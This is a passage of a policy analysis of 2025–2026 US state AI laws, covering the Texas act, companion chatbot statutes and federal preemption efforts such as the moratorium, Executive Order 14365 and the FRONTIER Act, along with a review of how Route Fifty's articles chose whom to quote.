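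The version that Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 22, 2025, is a "significant departure" from that draft, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*. It forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with intent to discriminate, impair constitutional rights or incite people to harmful or criminal acts. Developers can test systems for 36 months in a "sandbox", a program that gives them some legal protection. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that companies have fewer and much narrower duties than in Colorado, while government agencies face new conditions on their own use of AI. The act also overrides local AI rules. Teale does not appear to have written an article on the act, though the agency conditions and the override of local rules would matter to Route Fifty's readers.

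Suppose the applicant had applied in Dallas, and neither the developer nor the employer had noticed that the software gave older people lower scores. Under the first draft's definition, unlawful discrimination by the software would have been enough. The final act requires proof that one of the companies intended the discrimination. The pattern in the scores may suggest intent but doesn't prove it. An email asking the developer to screen out older applicants would be better evidence, but no such email exists in this case, and she would have no easy way to obtain it if it did.

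An employer that never checks its software therefore has little to fear from the ban. Colorado's 2024 law required a yearly check. The case for the Texas rule is that it doesn't punish a company for a pattern it neither wanted nor knew about. It also gives the company less reason to adjust scores by age or race as a precaution. The Justice Department's complaint about Colorado's law was that it gave companies a reason to do so.

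Capriglione called the final version "outcomes-based", which is an odd description of its rule on discrimination, because a discriminatory outcome alone does not violate that rule.

The act does give the state more power to investigate. Unlike the applicant, the attorney general can demand "high-level" information from a company about its AI system, and Ferraro and Saber expected many private businesses to come under review as a result. But a general description of a system is unlikely to reveal anyone's motives. The applicant might still have a claim under existing employment discrimination law, which does not always require proof of intent.

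### Chatbots

Teale included chatbots in his December 2025 list of issues but does not appear to have written an article on chatbot laws. Chatbots became the busiest area of state AI legislation in 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of children who had used AI companions.

California and New York passed the first companion chatbot laws in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, both laws define an AI companion as a system that simulates a continuing human relationship by asking about a user's life and remembering the answers.

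The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Babwah Brennen counted 14 new laws by July 1. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts 16 by the end of July. The totals probably differ because the dates differ and trackers include different laws. Using the highest figures, about one bill in eight became law. By Babwah Brennen's count, Republicans controlled eight of the states that passed laws and Democrats controlled six. The exception for child safety in President Trump's order against state AI laws helped these laws pass.

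*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the two laws from 2025 with ten from 2026, nine of which take effect in 2027. All twelve require a provider to tell users they are talking to an AI system. New York and Washington also require a reminder every three hours during a conversation, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

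All twelve also require a procedure for detecting when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Oregon also requires the provider to have a further response ready, based on clinical best practices, if the user keeps expressing such thoughts after the referral. It lets individuals sue, which Colorado's 2024 law did not.

Ten of the laws add protections for minors. These generally require providers to take reasonable measures to block sexual content, to keep the chatbot from rewarding longer use or discouraging children from asking adults for help, and to give parents some control. Most apply only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado, which had just narrowed its law on discrimination, went further than most by requiring providers to make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate users' ages.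 Connecticut bans a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accepts that children need protection but objects to age verification and vague definitions of harm. It argues that legislators are reusing social media rules that didn't work and inconvenience adults. JCOTS found documented cases of emotional dependence, delusions and suicide among chatbot users, but little research showing that particular design features cause such harm across the population. It recommended legislation anyway, partly to force companies to release information researchers need.

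JCOTS concluded that separating "companions" from other chatbots makes little sense as policy, because people also turn to general-purpose products such as ChatGPT for emotional support. Five of the twelve laws, including Colorado's, use a broader definition that covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exemptions for business tools and some other narrow uses. Technology companies have been trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

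## Federal attempts to block state AI laws, and the patchwork argument

Between May 2025 and late 2026, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. None of these attempts produced a federal statute. In early December 2026, a state's AI law still applied unless the state had changed it or a court had stopped its enforcement. Most of the articles on AI law that can be credited to Teale are about this dispute.

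### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the Republicans' budget bill that would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Teale quoted the text in *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) and warned that it might violate the Senate's Byrd Rule. The rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of budget bills, which need only a simple majority in the Senate.

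The committee approved the bill 30 to 24 along party lines, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025). Republicans then exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* explains, and the House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she regretted voting for the bill, which she could have defeated by voting against it.

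The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the outright ban with a financial penalty. In Route Fifty's *Senate reconciliation bill text tweaks state AI regulation ban* (2025), Teale reported that states regulating AI would lose federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Making the moratorium a condition on spending probably helped it comply with the Byrd Rule, and the Senate parliamentarian allowed a later draft.

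Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. That draft added $500 million to BEAD, the federal broadband program, for states that agreed not to enforce AI laws (Bullock and Arnold, *The AI Moratorium*, 2025). Divided equally, this would be $10 million per state, which a large state could afford to refuse. But Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording could put all $42.45 billion of BEAD at risk, which Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, denied (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025). Teale's June article, written earlier in the negotiations, gives no amounts.

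Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, but their compromise failed. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Trump signed the bill without it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The vote count overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal after his compromise failed.

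In his next article, *AI moratorium could return despite removal from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’* (Route Fifty, 2025), Teale warned that supporters would try again. He quoted the ALFA Institute, a technology group backed by former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy, which predicted that the idea would "live to fight another day".

### The executive order

By early December, Teale was reporting that a new attempt at preemption might come through a presidential order, which had leaked in draft, or the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Route Fifty also noted that Trump's AI Action Plan had suggested limiting federal funds for states with strict AI rules. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, and Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025.

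Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it judged onerous, with help from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. A state with such a law would become ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for new internet connections. More than 160 legislators from 28 states wrote that they needed these funds for things like telehealth, cybersecurity and training telecom workers.

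Teale covered the signing in Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges*. He wrote that some laws were exempt from preemption, including those on child safety and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. In the order, these exemptions apply only to the legislation the White House was to recommend to Congress. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, so state officials cannot rely on them to protect a chatbot law from challenge.

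### Why an order cannot preempt state law

The article's first sentence describes the order as "preempting" state laws that the federal government considers cumbersome, but an executive order cannot preempt state law on its own. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but Congress makes federal law. A president can instruct federal agencies, and an agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power. Alan Butler, executive director of the privacy group EPIC, made this objection within days of the signing.

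The order therefore depends on persuading judges or putting pressure on states. It directed the task force to argue in court, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution's commerce clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not favor its own businesses over those elsewhere or burden interstate trade too heavily. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Route Fifty that the administration's reading of the clause was "flimsy and overly broad".

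Carson campaigns against preemption, but Supreme Court precedent mostly supports his view. In 2023, the court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states. The law's large effect on out-of-state businesses was not enough to invalidate it. Colorado's law treats the maker of the Denver employer's ranking software the same way whether it is based in Colorado or Texas, so it would be hard to show that the state favors its own companies.

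The patchwork argument would be stronger against a law on how companies train their models, because a developer can give applicants in Colorado an extra notice but can't easily train a separate model for each state. A court could strike down such a law if its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed its local benefit, though challengers rarely win that argument. In the Colorado case, the Justice Department mainly made a different constitutional claim, that the law encouraged discrimination.

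Threatening to withhold money can work without a court ruling, because a state may drop a bill to avoid losing it. If a state did lose its BEAD funds, it could argue that Congress sets the conditions on grants and that the Senate had removed a similar condition five months before the order. In a letter that Teale quoted in early December, House Democrats accused the administration of threatening to "impound" money that Congress had already approved.

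The Justice Department's case in Colorado is on hold without a ruling. In August 2026, the department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling from the task force's work as something to watch for. That month, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) described the department's newer, separate task force on AI misuse, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement.

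### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Denver employer would probably have kept its duties under Colorado law, but the developer might have lost some of its duties.

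Route Fifty's unsigned article on the draft reports the three-year ban but not the federal duties that would have come with it. It also quotes, without comment, a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers who said the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The complaint was fair on discrimination and privacy, but the draft did propose federal rules on catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

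The draft appears not to have advanced as a whole. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would set federal requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. States could still protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and regulate companies that use AI.

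Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. It could be hard to tell which state laws are stricter. If federal law required a detailed incident report within 30 days and a state required a brief one within three, a court would have to decide which protected the public better.

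If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

### The patchwork argument

The business case against state laws is mainly about fixed costs. Suppose the company that makes the ranking software sells it in ten states with AI laws, and each law costs it $40,000 a year in legal advice and paperwork. The $400,000 total would be 20 percent of revenue for a startup that takes in $2 million, but 0.04 percent for a company that takes in $1 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why the startup lobby Engine and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce both say small companies suffer most. Richards (2025) made this argument for the chamber during the moratorium debate.

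Matt Schruers, chief executive of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), raised a more serious problem at a panel on December 1, 2026. He said some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they can collect or keep for that purpose (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also worried that states would define AI products differently and that some services would leave states where compliance became too difficult.

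Other supporters of preemption object that one or two big states can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, wrote after the moratorium failed that "Sacramento and Albany lawmakers now call the shots for the nation". If a company can't afford to build different products for different states, it may follow the strictest law everywhere, and Texans would get rules written by California lawmakers they never voted for. This objection partly conflicts with the complaint about fragmentation, because if companies all follow California's rule, they no longer face a different one in each state.

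Along with these arguments, the White House also cited competition from China. In March 2026, it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In Teale's article on the signed order, Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance argued more mildly that a national approach would encourage businesses to adopt AI.

### The states' replies

State officials of both parties often describe the states as "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules and learn from the results. Seventeen Republican governors used the phrase in a letter against the moratorium. There is some evidence that states do learn this way. Texas legislators started from Colorado's approach and rejected most of it, and Colorado later narrowed its own law. But Colorado's original law never took effect, so although the state learned how much companies objected to it, nobody found out whether its impact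 assessments would have reduced discrimination.

States also argue that they are closer to the people AI affects. Asha Palmer of Skillsoft, a training software company, told Teale that what is a harm in California "may not be a harm in Maryland". This argument is stronger for AI in schools or policing than for the most powerful models, which carry much the same risks everywhere. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah and a frequent critic of preemption, said at the December panel that he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He would keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states.

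The most persuasive argument against the 2025 moratorium was that it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Blackburn, who opposed it as drafted, said Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive", according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). Many state officials want a federal law. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to pass one in September 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The argument is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal rules in the areas where it limits the states.

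### Do state laws conflict?

The number of state AI bills, which supporters of preemption often cite, exaggerates the problem. By NCSL's count, only about one in ten of the 2025 bills became law. Estimates of the total also differ. Thierer counted more than 1,000 bills in May 2025, while the Transparency Coalition, which supports regulation, counted nearly 600 in 45 states that month, probably because it used a narrower definition.

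Jones (2026) reported in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that nearly every state with an active session in 2026 had introduced AI legislation. But the bills have become narrower, according to Levy (2026) in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

The laws that passed overlap a good deal. New York changed its law on powerful models to match California's, and Fiefia's proposal for Utah has the same main elements: published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who raise concerns. Illinois added outside audits, which a company can get without breaking California's law. The twelve companion chatbot laws share core requirements and differ mainly in which chatbots they cover and how far they protect minors.

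Most of these differences add work without forcing a company to break one law to obey another. Age verification comes closest to a conflict, but even there a company may be able to check a user's age and then delete the data. The evidence therefore better supports the complaint that the patchwork is costly than the complaint that state laws contradict each other. Those costs will grow if each new state adds its own definitions and deadlines.

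### Whom the articles quote

The table shows how many people and groups Route Fifty quoted in seven articles as supporting or opposing federal limits on state laws. A joint letter or statement counts once, and the count excludes Trump and the White House.

| Article | Credited to | Against limits | For limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Teale | 4 | 1 |
| House vote, late May 2025 | Route Fifty | 5 | 4 |
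| Senate version, June 2025 | Teale | 6 | 0 |
| Moratorium's removal, July 2025 | Teale | 3 | 2 |
| Leaked order, early December 2025 | Teale | 5 | 1 |
| Signed order, mid-December 2025 | Teale | 5 | 2 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Route Fifty | 3 | 0 |

Opponents of preemption outnumber supporters 31 to 10 overall and 23 to 6 in Teale's own articles. The early December article quotes NCSL's leaders, NASCIO, a letter from almost 300 state lawmakers, House Democrats and the Harvard security expert Bruce Schneier. Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission is the only named supporter it quotes, and it quotes only two of his words. The mid-December article quotes Carson, California Governor Gavin Newsom, California state Senator Thomas Umberg, civil rights leader Maya Wiley and the letter about BEAD. It ends with short comments from Albright and Tim Miller of Dataminr, an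 AI company.

The June 2026 article quotes law professor Zephyr Teachout, civil rights advocate Alejandra Montoya-Boyer and the state lawmakers' letter, but none of the draft's sponsors or other supporters.

Teale's July article is less one-sided than it looks from the numbers alone. It quotes about 225 words from Thierer and the ALFA Institute and about 220 from their opponents. Route Fifty also ran an article built around a supporter of the moratorium, *Congress’ AI moratorium isn’t dead yet, Rep. McCormick says* (2025), from an event that its parent company organized.

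Route Fifty is written for state and local officials, whose associations readily supply comments, and this probably explains part of the imbalance. But Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, appears in six of the seven articles, more often than either NCSL or NASCIO. It supplied statements, coordinated lawmakers' letters and hosted the press conferences that two of the articles quote. This organized campaign made one side easy to quote, and reporters at a small publication may not have had time to look for the other.

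The June 2026 article's omissions also can't be attributed to its readership, because a state official reading it would have wanted to know which of the state's laws would survive and what federal rules would replace the rest.
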